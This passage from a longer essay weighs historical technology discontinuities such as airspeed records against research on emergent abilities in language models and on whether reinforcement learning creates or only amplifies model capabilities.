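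The propeller's limit held up better than the one experts calculated for optical lithography. A German piston-engined aircraft set a speed record of 469 mph in 1939, and piston-engined aircraft have since raised that record by less than 15%. Jets have exceeded 2,000 mph. Scaling up propeller aircraft would not have been enough to reach very high speeds.

Yet the jet's arrival hardly shows in the overall speed record. The first official jet record, in 1945, was 606 mph, 137 mph faster than the record set six and a half years earlier. At the average rate before the mid-1950s, 16 mph a year, that increase would have taken about eight and a half years. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in flight airspeed records* finds only one discontinuity between 1903 and 1976. In 1956 the British Fairey Delta 2 raised the record from 822 to 1,132 mph, 19 years ahead of the earlier trend. The RAF Museum's *Fairey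 Delta 2* describes a supersonic research aircraft with a triangular wing and an afterburner, which burns extra fuel in the jet's exhaust. Engineers made this leap by improving jets, 17 years after the first turbojet flight.

After that the record rose much faster, by an average of 129 mph a year until 1965. Jet vehicles had a similar effect on land. AI Impacts (2019) reports that soon after they appeared, growth in the land speed record rose from 1.8 to 164 mph a year, with no ten-year discontinuity on the overall trend. So a successor can transform a field without an immediate leap, and looking only for leaps would miss much of the evidence that supports the critics.

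The jet did not replace the propeller everywhere either. Cattani (2024), in *Resource reallocation across successive systemic innovations*, treats the change from piston engines to jets in civil aviation as three separate innovations: the turbojet, the turboprop and the turbofan. In a turboprop, a gas turbine replaces the piston engine but still turns a propeller. This uses less fuel than a pure jet at moderate speeds, and turboprops still fly many short routes.

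### Progress before and after major advances

In the AI Impacts data, progress often speeds up after a new technology arrives. For example, the highest temperature at which superconductors work had been rising by 0.41 kelvin a year, but rose by 5.7 kelvin a year after researchers discovered new ceramic superconductors. Grace found sharp changes in the rate of progress in 15 of 38 trends, and in 14 of those 15, at least one such change coincided with a discontinuity. Grace made this count quickly and recommends checking it.

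Rick Korzekwa, who also worked on the investigation, later described several patterns in major advances but didn't test how widely they hold. The first version is usually almost useless, like the 1858 telegraph cable. Progress tends to speed up afterwards, though it has often been fast beforehand too, with only specialists noticing. Experts also tend to disagree about which approach will work before the first success.

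Each pattern has exceptions or weaknesses. Nuclear weapons were devastating from the start, partly because the materials were too scarce for a series of crude prototypes. Computer chips improved at a steady rate through several changes in the underlying technology. Korzekwa also left out many record-breaking ships and buildings because they depended mainly on someone having the money and desire to build them, not on changes in methods.

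The data support that distinction. AI Impacts separates a product's main purpose from its individual features, such as a ship's size or a building's height. The 16 trends in features had an average of 4.6 discontinuities each, compared with 0.7 for the other 22 trends. The Paris Gun, for example, fired shells about 25 miles high, when the previous known record was about one mile, but it was inaccurate and wore out its barrels quickly. Grace suggests that such a gun had been feasible for some time but that nobody had thought it worth building. Leaps from larger versions of an old technology may therefore come from a sudden decision to spend more or to sacrifice other qualities, and they need not be useful.

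AI Impacts' *Were nuclear weapons cost-effective explosives?* offers a possible reason why progress may be smoother on the measures people care about most: people search hard for improvements on them, and there are many small ones to find. Critics reply that someone who picks the measure and the period afterwards can make almost any advance look smooth. The arrival of nuclear weapons looks smooth in cost per ton of explosive power, but that would have been little help to a general in 1945 who wanted to know what one aircraft could destroy. This is a good reason to choose measures in advance, but measures that show smooth progress can still help with forecasting.

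### What base rate a forecaster can use

About 32% of the trends that AI Impacts examined had at least one large, robust discontinuity. Because AI Impacts looked for discontinuous trends, it treats its figures as a loose upper bound on how often discontinuities occur in similar trends. On average, these discontinuities supplied 14% of all progress in a trend and occurred about once per thousand years in each trend. That rate is hard to apply to modern technology, because some trends include long stretches of ancient history and most of the discontinuities came after 1800.

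Sempere tried to avoid the selection problem by going through 50 technologies from a Wikipedia list whose editors had not chosen them with leaps in mind. Sempere judged that 12 had a big discontinuity and guessed that about four would pass AI Impacts' stricter test, which suggests a rate of roughly 10% over a technology's lifetime. The sample is more representative, but the estimates rest on one person's judgement after fairly brief reading.

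These rates measure how often technologies leap, but the critics need to know how often scaling up an existing technology produces a new kind of capability, and how often introducing a new principle does. A list of leaps cannot provide either rate, because it omits most of the attempts that failed to produce one. Suppose engineers made 1,000 attempts to enlarge an old technology and 20 attempts to introduce a new one, and ten of each produced a leap. Half the leaps would then come from larger old technologies, although each attempt to introduce a new one would be 50 times as likely to produce a leap. Scaling could instead have the higher success rate, if most new principles fail in the laboratory and nobody records them.

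## Whether abilities appear abruptly as language models grow

Language models offer a more direct test of scaling than ships or aeroplanes, because researchers have trained the same architecture at many sizes and published the failures along with the successes. If a large model can do something that smaller models of the same design cannot, this counts against the premise that scale gives only more of the same. In 2022 many researchers believed they had found such cases. A year later others argued that most of them came from how people had scored the tests.

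### The claim of emergent abilities

In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022), Wei, Tay and colleagues called an ability emergent if larger models have it and smaller ones lack it. As models grow, scores on such an ability stay near chance and then climb well above it. A later survey, *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), counts 137 abilities in Wei, Tay and colleagues' full list.

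One example is arithmetic, on which GPT-3 improved sharply with size. Its scores began to climb at 13 billion parameters and about 2 × 10²² training operations, while those of Google's LaMDA began to climb at 68 billion parameters and about 10²³ operations. Another example is MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exams in 57 subjects. Models with around 10 billion parameters did no better than guessing, while models with 70 to 280 billion did substantially better.

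Some techniques also worked only in large models. Having a model write out its reasoning before answering worked better than asking for the answer directly only when the model was trained with at least about 10²³ operations. Fine-tuning (further training on examples of a task) with written instructions made models with 8 billion parameters or fewer worse but improved one with 68 billion. Other researchers soon got the same benefit from smaller models of a somewhat different design. Wei and colleagues therefore warned that the threshold for an ability is not fixed, since better data or training can lower it. For example, a 13-billion-parameter model in Meta's LLaMA series soon beat the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 on MMLU because it was trained on more text that had been better filtered.

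This definition doesn't require a sudden change or a surprise, but people often use the word to suggest that the ability arrives suddenly and that nobody could have foreseen it. These two claims need separate evidence.

### How scoring can produce a jump

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argued that many reported jumps arise in the same way as the one on the pages of 20 sums: the models improve smoothly, and the method of scoring produces the jump. Suppose an answer has L tokens and the test gives credit only if every token is right. If the model gets each token right with probability p, and its errors are independent, then

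share of fully correct answers = p^L

average number of wrong tokens = L(1 − p)

For a five-token answer, the two measures give very different pictures of the same progress:

| Chance that each token is right | Fully correct answers | Wrong tokens per answer, on average |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 3% | 2.5 |
| 60% | 8% | 2.0 |
| 70% | 17% | 1.5 |
| 80% | 33% | 1.0 |
| 90% | 59% | 0.5 |

The number of wrong tokens falls by the same amount at each step, while the all-or-nothing score gains 5 points in the first step and 26 in the last. Small tests exaggerate the effect. A model that gets each token right 20% of the time answers about one question in 3,000 correctly, so it will almost certainly score zero on a 100-question test and seem to lack the ability.

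Multiple-choice tests can hide progress in another way, because they usually give a mark only if the model assigns its highest probability to the right option. On a question with two options, a rise in the right option's probability from 49% to 51% takes the mark from zero to one. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a work on the theory of deep learning, describes the general case, in which an underlying score rises gradually with scale s, as in z = a · log s + b, but the test records only whether z exceeds a threshold τ. The recorded result then jumps although z does not. An average over many questions jumps only if their thresholds lie close together.

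Schaeffer and colleagues checked the argument on four GPT-3 models with 350 million to 175 billion parameters, using two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition. When they scored the same answers by the number of wrong tokens, performance improved smoothly. When they kept the all-or-nothing score but added many more questions, even the small models did better than chance. They also looked at claimed emergent abilities on BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tests, and found that over 92% of the claims relied on exact matching or multiple-choice marking. For LaMDA, whose outputs were public, several of the jumps vanished under other measures, but the 92% figure alone doesn't show that the rest would.

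Schaeffer told Stanford HAI, the university's AI institute, that bigger models perform better, but that there was no evidence of a whole greater than the sum of its parts. This offers some reassurance to people who fear sudden surprises, but much less support for the claim that scaling can't produce an ability. On Schaeffer's account, small models already had some ability to add but almost never got an entire addition problem right, while larger models usually did.

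### Jumps that survive smoother measures

Quanta Magazine reported that other scientists did not think the argument fully dispelled the idea of emergence. One objection is that some tasks are useful only when done entirely correctly. For example, a payment with one wrong digit in the account number goes to the wrong person. Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, point out that in many practical and policy settings the measure people care about is discontinuous. Smoother measures can also be misleading. If the right answer to a sum is 2,234 and a model writes 9,234, counting wrong digits gives only one error, though the answer is 7,000 too high.

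Other jumps remain when researchers change the measure. In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) trained more than 30 models with 300 million to 32 billion parameters, all on the same English and Chinese text. They compared each model's pretraining loss with its results on 12 sets of test questions. Models with the same loss did about equally well, whatever their size.

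On eight of the 12 sets, scores improved steadily as the loss fell. On the other four, they stayed at the level of guessing until the loss fell to about 2.2, then began to rise. These four were MMLU, a similar Chinese exam, a set of school mathematics problems called GSM8K, and its Chinese translation. None of the 28 smaller models that Du and colleagues trained on up to 500 billion tokens did much better than chance on these four sets.

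Du and colleagues tested whether multiple-choice marking had caused the threshold by also measuring the probability that the models gave to the correct option on the two exams. This continuous measure turned upwards at about the same loss. The Brier score, another continuous measure, had begun to improve earlier. It adds up the squared differences between the model's probabilities and the truth, so lower is better. But it can improve without the model getting any better at choosing answers. With four options, a model that guesses at random with complete confidence has an average Brier score of 1.5, while one that gives every option 25% scores 0.75, even though neither can tell which option is correct. Schaeffer and colleagues had used the Brier score to smooth out LaMDA's jumps, so some of the smooth progress they found may have been in judging confidence.

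The figure of 2.2 applies only to this training text and this way of dividing it into tokens. Loss predicts benchmark performance much less well across models from different developers. Patel, Reddy and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics*, ranked 18 reasoning models by their loss on ordinary web text and by their performance on six hard benchmarks. The average rank correlation was only 0.36.

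### Different outcomes at the same size

Most graphs of emergence show one training run at each model size. A number called the seed determines the run's random starting parameters and the random order of its data. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) repeated the same training with many seeds to see how much the results depended on chance.

In one experiment, researchers trained small transformers to add numbers of up to 35 digits and tested them on 40-digit numbers, with 200 random seeds for each model size. At many sizes, some models could handle the longer numbers and others largely failed, with few in between. As the models grew, the share of successful runs and the average score rose gradually, but the most common result jumped from failure to success.

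A gradual rise in the chance that a model learns an ability can look like a threshold. Suppose that chance is 10%, 40%, 70% and 95% at four successive sizes. A laboratory that trains one model of each size may well see two failures followed by two successes, and conclude that the ability requires the third size. Another laboratory might find it at the second. Each model has either learned the ability or not, so the jump between individual models is real in both cases, but the size at which it occurs is partly due to chance.

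The clusters did not come from all-or-nothing scoring. Zhao and colleagues still found two groups when they used a continuous measure, the largest loss on any token in the answer. They also found a true minimum size. In one series of models, none succeeded with fewer than three layers (successive stages of processing), and in another, which varied width, none succeeded with fewer than two attention heads (attention operations that run side by side within a layer). Single-layer models failed on the longer numbers no matter how wide they were.

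Nobody knows how far this applies to frontier models, because training such a model hundreds of times would cost too much. The two clusters also appeared in a test of English grammar, which is some evidence that they are not specific to arithmetic. But the grammar models had at most six layers and were trained on artificial sentences.

### Induction heads

If the jumps are sometimes real, something inside the network must change while the training loss falls smoothly. The best-understood case is the induction head, which lets a model continue a pattern that appeared earlier in the same text. If "Mrs Dursley" has appeared once, a model with induction heads will predict "Dursley" when "Mrs" appears again.

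The procedure takes two attention heads in different layers. The first adds the preceding token to each token's record, so the record for "Dursley" includes the fact that "Mrs" came before it. When the model reaches the second "Mrs", the other head finds the record that lists "Mrs" as the preceding token, which is the one for "Dursley", and raises the probability of that word. The procedure also works on random sequences the model has never seen, so the model is applying a rule rather than recalling familiar phrases.

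*In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) followed 34 transformers through training and measured how much better each predicted the 500th token of a passage than the 50th. In models with more than one layer, the difference in loss rose from under 0.15 to about 0.4 between roughly 2.5 and 5 billion training tokens, then stayed there. A difference of 0.4 means that the probability given to the correct token was typically about 1.5 times as high at the 500th token as at the 50th. Induction heads formed in the same short period. When the researchers removed these heads from small models made only of attention layers, nearly all the advantage at the later token disappeared.

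One-layer models never developed it, because the second head needs the output of the first and heads in a single layer work at the same time. According to Kendiukhov (2025), *A Review of Developmental Interpretability in Large Language Models*, a transformer with no attention layers learns only which token tends to follow which, and one with a single layer can also learn patterns in which a token somewhere earlier in the text affects the prediction. With two layers, heads in the second can use the output of heads in the first.

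Olsson and colleagues then changed the architecture so that each token's record could include information about the previous token from the start. With this change, one-layer models showed the same leap. Developers normally add layers when they enlarge a transformer, so in this small case a change of architecture led to the same ability as an increase in scale.

Induction heads almost certainly carry over to larger models in some form, but they give little basis for predicting what will appear at the next size. In large models they form in the first 1 or 2% of training. Olsson and colleagues did not remove induction heads from their largest models, so their evidence for those models is only correlational and comes from as few as 15 snapshots of training.

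Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, connect such mechanisms with the effect of the random seed. They studied models of five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters, with ten seeds for each size. All ten runs at each of the two largest sizes learned to continue a repeated sequence, while some smaller models never did. Larger models also learned the task earlier on average. In each successful run, the probability of the correct token stayed very low and then rose sharply between two saved versions of the model.

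The researchers took the attention patterns of 16 heads from just after a jump and imposed them on the version from just before it. This recovered most of the improvement, which is good evidence that learning where to attend had been the obstacle. Critics can also point to one artificial task on which a network that mixes information between tokens without attention learned the right pattern about ten times as well as a transformer. The largest model in the main experiment was also tiny by current standards, and each task was a single example with a one-token answer.

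### Grokking in larger models

*Grokking* (Power, Burda and colleagues, 2022) first reported the long delay between memorising examples and getting new ones right. The small addition network that Nanda and colleagues analysed is the clearest case of more training alone producing a new internal method. But it was trained on its few thousand examples about 10,000 times, whereas developers usually train large language models on most of their text about once.

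Grokking is also less striking outside arithmetic. *Omnigrok* (2022) reports it on images of handwritten digits, film reviews and data about molecules, but the effect was relatively weak and needed a slightly unusual training setup.

In *Grokking in LLM Pretraining?*, Li, Fan and Zhou (2025) looked for grokking in OLMoE, a language model with 7 billion parameters. They compared ten versions saved during pretraining, using 10,000 training samples and 10,000 test samples in each of four areas, including mathematics and programming. They counted a training text as memorised once its loss fell and stayed low. Accuracy on related test questions often rose well after that, and the delay was longer for harder material. Groups of texts went through this at different times, so the model as a whole had no single moment of grokking.

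This is only weak evidence of abrupt change. Li and colleagues sorted the test questions by when the model began to answer them consistently, which by itself makes each group's accuracy rise steeply. They also acknowledge that a low loss on a text the model has seen at most once may reflect general knowledge more than memory. The study makes it plausible that useful reorganisation continues inside a large model after the loss on some texts has levelled off, but it does not show that frontier models acquire abilities the way the small adding network did.

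### Tasks that need several skills at once

Composition, or using several skills together, can produce a jump even if each skill improves gradually. If a task needs five independent skills, and the chance of applying each one correctly rises from 50% to 90%, the success rate goes from 3% to 59%, as with five tokens. But here the jump is more than an effect of scoring, because the model can now finish a task it almost always failed before.

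MMLU is a simple case, since a model has to know the subject and reply with the letter of an option. Zhao and colleagues replaced some of the final parameters of Qwen2.5 models with random ones, then retrained the models on news articles mixed with exam questions, using 80 seeds. When exam questions made up 10% of the mix, the models with 0.5 billion parameters split into two groups. One scored near zero because it did not give valid answers, and the other scored at least 25%, the level of chance. The models with 1.5 billion parameters consistently scored around chance or above.

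The larger models therefore differed mainly in learning the format more reliably. Some of the published thresholds on MMLU may likewise show when models learned to answer multiple-choice questions rather than when they learned history or law. This can't explain the threshold Du and colleagues found on GSM8K, where models write free-form solutions.

*Scaling Trends for Multi-Hop Contextual Reasoning in Mid-Scale Language Models* (Steele and Katz, 2026) distinguished finding facts from combining them. Models read documents about an invented person or organisation and had to guess a password, such as by combining a relative's name with a birth year given elsewhere. LLaMA-2, with 13 billion parameters, found 82% of the relevant facts but solved only 3 of 15 problems, even when several copies worked together. If finding two to four facts had been the only difficulty, it should have solved between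 45% and 67% of the problems. The newer LLaMA-3, with 8 billion parameters, found 92% of the facts and solved 12 of the 15 problems.

So combining facts was a separate difficulty, but the smaller model handled it better, which suggests improvements in training. The whole study had 120 trials on four fairly small models. Steele and Katz estimate that combining facts becomes reliable at about 50 billion parameters, but they rightly call this speculative because they tested no model in that range.

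Composition probably matters for frontier models, because almost any long task needs several skills. Researchers disagree about whether it creates anything new. Lu and colleagues, in a study Havlík quotes, attribute supposedly emergent abilities to a combination of memory, knowledge of language and learning from examples in the prompt, and conclude that the abilities are not truly emergent. But a model that has all the ingredients and can't yet combine them will still fail the task, so anyone who wants the task done needs the model to learn to combine them.

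### Sudden changes that researchers can predict

A change can be abrupt and still predictable, as when water freezes at a known temperature. Gradual improvement can also be hard to forecast. On six BIG-Bench tasks, Wei and colleagues found that small models were giving steadily more probability to the correct answers while their scores stayed near chance. They could not tell from this at what size the scores would start to rise.

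Snell and colleagues tried to make that prediction using only models that still scored at chance. They had noticed that fine-tuning a model on a task makes the ability appear in weaker models, and that more examples make it appear in weaker models still. They describe the score by

score = A · max(E − L, 0) + B

where L is the pretraining loss, B is the score before the ability appears, E is the loss at which improvement begins, and A is how fast it then proceeds. The loss E depends on the number of fine-tuning examples D:

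E(D) = k · (log D)^α + C

The researchers fine-tuned weak models with different numbers of examples, fitted these formulas to the results, and extended the curve down to the handful of examples in an ordinary prompt. On four benchmarks, the predicted loss was within 0.1 of the true loss. In the best cases, the models they used were trained with a quarter of the computation at which the ability appeared.

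A factor of four is useful to a developer planning the next training run, but it gives a government little time to prepare. In the experiment, some weak models that had only guessed when prompted could also do better than chance after fine-tuning on a few hundred examples. Their earlier failures therefore did not show that models of that strength were incapable of learning the task.

More recent methods measure progress before a model can solve any problems. Patel and colleagues give a model an expert's solution and measure how well it predicts each token. A model that can't find the crucial step on its own may still assign it a high probability when given the earlier steps. They use these measurements to forecast accuracy later in a training run, at up to 18 times the computation used so far, with about half the error of existing methods.

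Howe (2026), in *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, predicted a sudden change from its mechanism. In 30 small transformers that differed only in their seeds, the head that notes the previous token, which is the first half of the induction mechanism, formed before the rest. Its timing almost perfectly predicted when the complete ability would appear, with a rank correlation of 0.977, and typically gave 975 training steps of warning, about 15% of the run. But in ten models that could not develop the full ability, and where noting the previous token was useful for another reason, the head gave a false alarm every time. A test that also checked other parts of the mechanism gave no false alarms. The method requires researchers to know the mechanism already, and they don't know it for project planning or most other things agents do.

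If an ability appears as models scale, that counts against the premise that new kinds of capability require a successor technology. It counts just as much whether the ability grows slowly and predictably or appears overnight. Forecasters have good reason to care about suddenness and warning time, but neither decides whether a successor technology is needed.

### What a failure at one size shows

The list by Wei and colleagues includes Word in Context, a test of whether a model can tell if a word has the same meaning in two sentences. In 2020, GPT-3 with 175 billion parameters did no better than guessing when given one worked example. Its developers suggested that the cause might be its architecture, which reads only from left to right, or its training to predict the next token. They proposed a model of similar size that could use the text on both sides of a word.

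DeepMind's Chinchilla also failed the test, despite using somewhat more training computation. Google then scaled up PaLM, which also reads from left to right. With 62 billion parameters and about 3 × 10²³ operations, it was still near chance. With 540 billion parameters and about 2.5 × 10²⁴ operations, roughly eight times as much computation, it did clearly better. The guess that the design was at fault was well informed and had seemed right for two years, but more computation was enough to improve the result.

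The guess about the cause may still have been right. A model that read in both directions might have passed with far less computation, just as one-layer transformers could form induction heads after a small design change. But the failure did not show that the design had to change, and it would have been a mistake to conclude that left-to-right models cannot do the task.

Researchers can sometimes justify saying that scaling cannot produce an ability. An ordinary one-layer transformer cannot form an induction head, however wide it is. This conclusion rests on how attention heads pass on information, not on a series of failed attempts, and it applies only to models with one layer. Anyone who claims that scaling cannot give agents an ability therefore has to say what may grow, what stays fixed, and why the obstacle would remain.

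The successes don't justify the opposite claim either. In 2022, even the largest GPT-3 and PaLM models scored at chance on dozens of BIG-Bench tasks. Wei and colleagues called these tasks prime candidates for future emergence, but no one could tell from the scores which tasks models would improve on with more scale, or how much scale that would take.

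## Whether reinforcement learning creates capabilities or draws out existing ones

Developers built recent agents largely by scaling reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. If this training gives models abilities they lacked before, that counts against the premise that new kinds of capability come only with a successor technology. Some researchers think the training mostly makes a model do reliably what it could already do occasionally. Researchers often disagree about this because they have tested models with different starting points.

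### One step of training

Suppose a model is learning to solve mathematics problems with known answers. Many developers use a method called GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), in which one step goes like this:

1. The model writes several solutions to the same problem, say eight.
2. A program compares each final answer with the known one and gives the solution a reward of 1 or 0.
3. The program calculates each solution's advantage, A = (r − m)/s, where r is its reward, m is the group's average reward and s is the standard deviation of the rewards.
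4. Training adjusts the parameters to make the tokens in solutions with a positive advantage more likely, and those in the others less likely.

If two of the eight solutions are right, the mean reward m is 0.25 and the standard deviation s is 0.43, so each right solution has an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. If all eight are wrong, every reward equals the mean and every advantage is zero. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Cai, Fang and colleagues, 2026) points out that the reward then gives the model nothing to learn from, on exactly the problems where it most needs a new approach. A model that solves a problem once in a million attempts would produce a success in only about one of every 125,000 groups of eight.

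### What pass@k measures

To find out whether training has added an ability, researchers need to know what the base model could do before. A single attempt per problem can miss a lot, so they often use pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, pass@k for that problem is 1 − (1 − p)^k. In practice, researchers make n attempts, count the c correct ones and calculate

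pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k attempts from n. With 2 correct attempts out of 10, for example, pass@5 is 1 − 56/252, or about 78%.

Now take a test with ten problems. Before training, the model has a 10% chance of solving each of eight problems and no chance on the other two. Training raises the 10% to 60% and leaves the two impossible problems as they were. The average scores are:

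| Attempts per problem | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8% | 48% |
| 8 | 46% | 80% |
| 64 | 80% | 80% |

The trained model is six times as likely to succeed on the first attempt, but it can solve only the same eight problems. If training had also left it unable to solve one of them, its pass@64 would be 70%, below the base model's.

### Base models that catch up

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found roughly this pattern in real models. They compared base models of 7 to 32 billion parameters with versions trained by reinforcement learning, using mathematics, programming and visual problems and allowing up to 1,024 attempts at each. (For the programming and visual problems, the starting models had already received some further training.) The trained models did better with one attempt, but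 with tens or hundreds of attempts the base models caught up and usually overtook them. On one mathematics benchmark, a base model with 32 billion parameters led its trained version by about 9 percentage points at 128 attempts.

Yue and colleagues also trained a model themselves, the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-7B. On 821 competition-style problems that it had not trained on, 150 steps of GRPO raised pass@1 from 10.2% to 25.1%, while pass@256 went from 69.1% to 68.3%. After 450 steps, pass@1 reached 28.3%, but pass@256 fell to 63.9%. More training therefore made the model more reliable on the problems it could solve, while reducing the number it could solve within 256 attempts.

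Lucky guesses could explain some of the base models' success. Answers in the AIME, an American mathematics competition, are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 1,024 random guesses would include the right one about 64% of the time. Yue and colleagues removed problems that the model could guess, read its reasoning on the seven hardest remaining problems it answered correctly, and found a sound solution to at least five. The results for programming were similar, and guessing is very unlikely to produce a program that passes all its tests.

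The evidence does not establish that every solution was already present in the base model. Yue and colleagues supported this claim by showing that base models gave the trained models' solutions a high probability, but they checked only two problems. In one list of programming problems, the trained model solved 20, including one the base model had not solved.

Some of the benchmarks also left little room for improvement. On one, Qwen2.5-7B already solved 96.2% of problems within 256 attempts before training, so a new ability could hardly have shown up. But on the 821 harder problems, the base model left about 31% unsolved and training did not reduce that share, so a lack of room for improvement doesn't explain that result.

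Yue and colleagues also tested a model of the same size that had learned from solutions written by DeepSeek-R1, a much stronger model. It outperformed its base model at every number of attempts. A 7-billion-parameter transformer could therefore learn to solve more of these problems, so the limit they had found came from the training method, not the architecture.

### Tasks that the base model could not do

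*ProRL* (Liu, Diao and colleagues, 2025), a study of prolonged reinforcement learning, reached a more optimistic conclusion. Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025) report in *RL Grokking Recipe* that ProRL extended the range of problems a model could solve on tasks where the base model did badly, particularly puzzles made of letters arranged in two dimensions. They add that such evidence often comes from training on large mixtures of tasks, which makes it hard to tell why the model improved.

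For a cleaner test, Sun and colleagues turned Manufactoria, a 2010 computer game about sorting robots, into a small programming language that no model could have seen before. In one family of tasks, the model must write a program that accepts a robot only if its coloured tape contains a given sequence, such as green, green, red, blue, blue. Qwen3-4B-Instruct, a model with 4 billion parameters, solved none of the 100 test problems, even with 128 attempts at each.

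Ordinary GRPO on 742 training problems did not improve the model, because no program passed all its tests and every reward was zero. Sun and colleagues then gave partial credit for each test a program passed. The model improved for about 100 steps and then stalled, with fewer than 1% of its programs fully correct. They then switched back to rewarding only fully correct programs. The success rate changed little for about 450 more steps, then rose sharply to nearly 100%. The trained model solved all 100 test problems.

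The model failed all 12,800 attempts, but its average success rate could still have been as high as about one in 4,000. Training used 768 attempts per step, so at that rate ordinary GRPO would have come across a success every five or six steps. GRPO's failure suggests that the true rate was much lower. Even with partial credit, the model never solved a harder family of Manufactoria tasks.

Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, tested whether reinforcement learning can teach a model to combine skills. They invented 25 functions that change a string of characters, gave them meaningless names such as func_16, and taught each one separately to the language model Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Then they hid the definitions and used reinforcement learning to train the model on problems that applied one function to the result of another. They tested it on functions it had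 not had to combine during reinforcement learning.

After reinforcement learning only on problems with two nested functions, the model's accuracy rose from about 5% to 30% on problems with three and from 1% to 15% on problems with four. In one control, reinforcement learning on single functions left accuracy near zero on problems with three or more. The other control used the same two-function problems for rejection fine-tuning, which trains a model on its own correct solutions, but accuracy on three-function problems never exceeded 2.6%.

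The ability also carried over to Countdown, a number puzzle. A model that had learned Countdown's basic skills but had practised combining skills only on strings solved 35% of the harder Countdown problems. Better recall of particular string solutions would not easily explain this result. Yuan and colleagues think studies like Yue's missed such gains because base models could already solve many of their problems, possibly after seeing similar ones in pretraining.

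Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe ruled out that last possibility in *RL Post-Training Builds Compositional Reasoning Strategies* (2026) by pretraining their own transformer on chains of simple symbol replacements. After reinforcement learning that rewarded only the final answer, the model solved new problems that the pretrained version rarely solved, even when given far more attempts.

### Experiments where combining skills failed

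Other researchers saw no such gain in similar experiments. In *OMEGA* (2025), reinforcement learning on separate mathematical skills often raised accuracy on each skill above 69%, but the models usually failed on problems that required combining two. Yuan and colleagues reply that this training never rewarded models for combining skills, which is consistent with their own control experiment on single functions.

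*Select and Improve* (Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman, 2026) is harder to answer this way, because its experiments did reward combinations. The researchers taught Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct arithmetic modulo 11 with symbols in place of numbers, then trained it by reinforcement learning on chains of three to five small problems, each using the answer to the one before. The model improved substantially on the longer chains if it had first seen worked examples with two parts. Without those examples it did not improve, even though it could solve the separate parts. The researchers acknowledge that this is in tension with Yuan's result.

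The researchers also tested whether the model would discover a new approach during reinforcement learning. Some problems gave a starting value and a list of operations. Others gave the result and asked for the starting value, which is easier to find by undoing the operations in reverse order. One version of the model had learned only to work forwards. It solved 10.7% of the longer reverse problems before reinforcement learning and 11.0% afterwards, while guessing among the 11 symbols would get about 9%. Another version had seen both approaches but chose between them at random. During reinforcement learning it learned which to use, and its accuracy on all problems rose from 47% to 96%.

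### Qu's three regimes

Qu (2026), in *Primitives and Paths*, argues that these results can all be right because the models began with different abilities. Before training, Qu asks whether the model can produce a complete correct solution within a realistic number of attempts, and whether it can carry out each component skill when someone tells it which one to use. The answers place a model and a task in one of three regimes, or suggest that the measurement has gone wrong:

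| | Every component skill works | Some component skill is missing |
|---|---|---|
| **Complete solutions turn up** | Amplification: training makes existing successes more frequent | Probably a faulty test, or the model uses another method |
| **Complete solutions are rare or absent** | Composition-limited: the model has the parts but can't put them together | Acquisition-limited: the model needs to learn a part first |

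Most of Yue's results are cases of amplification, and Yuan's experiment is a composition-limited case in which training succeeded. The boundaries between these categories are gradual and shift with the number of attempts that training allows.

Qu tested the framework on three models with 1 to 1.7 billion parameters, using two operations on five-digit strings. F moves the first digit to the end, and G adds 3 to the first digit, dropping any carry. Applying F to 48213 gives 82134, and applying G to that gives 12134. Each test problem needed two to four operations, including both F and G, and the checker accepted a solution only if every intermediate result was right.

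All the models in the next table could perform F and G separately almost without error. They differed in how many worked examples of combined operations they had seen before reinforcement learning. Qu used 64 attempts on each of 150 new problems and averaged the post-training results over three runs.

| Model | Examples of combinations | pass@64 before | pass@1 before | pass@1 after | pass@64 after |
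|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 100 | 18% | 6% | 45% | 48% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 300 | 89% | 75% | 99% | 100% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 100 | 7% | 5% | 31% | 32% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 300 | 53% | 19% | 87% | 97% |
| Gemma-3-1B | 0 | 0% | 0% | 48% | 50% |
| Gemma-3-1B | 100 | 63% | 55% | 98% | 99% |
| Gemma-3-1B | 300 | 99% | 96% | 99% | 100% |

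The results for the two Qwen models show that mastering every component is not enough if the model never samples a complete solution. Reinforcement learning changed nothing when there was no success to reward. A hundred examples of combinations were enough for the models to succeed occasionally, and reinforcement learning then raised pass@64 as well as pass@1. The improvement was therefore not limited to problems the models could already solve in 64 attempts.

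Gemma, an apparent exception, improved despite having no successes on the test problems. Qu later found in the training records that it had solved 6 of 2,000 training problems at least once in 64 attempts each. A few successes in 128,000 attempts may therefore be enough for improvement to begin, and a test on a small sample can easily miss them.

The evidence for the other half of the framework is weaker. Some models learned G only inside combinations. They scored close to zero on G alone, yet after reinforcement learning and 300 examples of combinations, they solved 17% to 40% of the combined problems at the first attempt. Qu acknowledges that no one has yet shown that measuring component skills improves predictions beyond knowing whether complete solutions appear.

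### Getting the first success

Developers can help a model learn a task on which it always fails at first. Sun and colleagues achieved near-complete success by giving the model partial credit. In another experiment, they first trained the model on related Manufactoria puzzles about recognising patterns, which also led to near-complete success. Training it first on equally hard puzzles about comparing numbers did not help.

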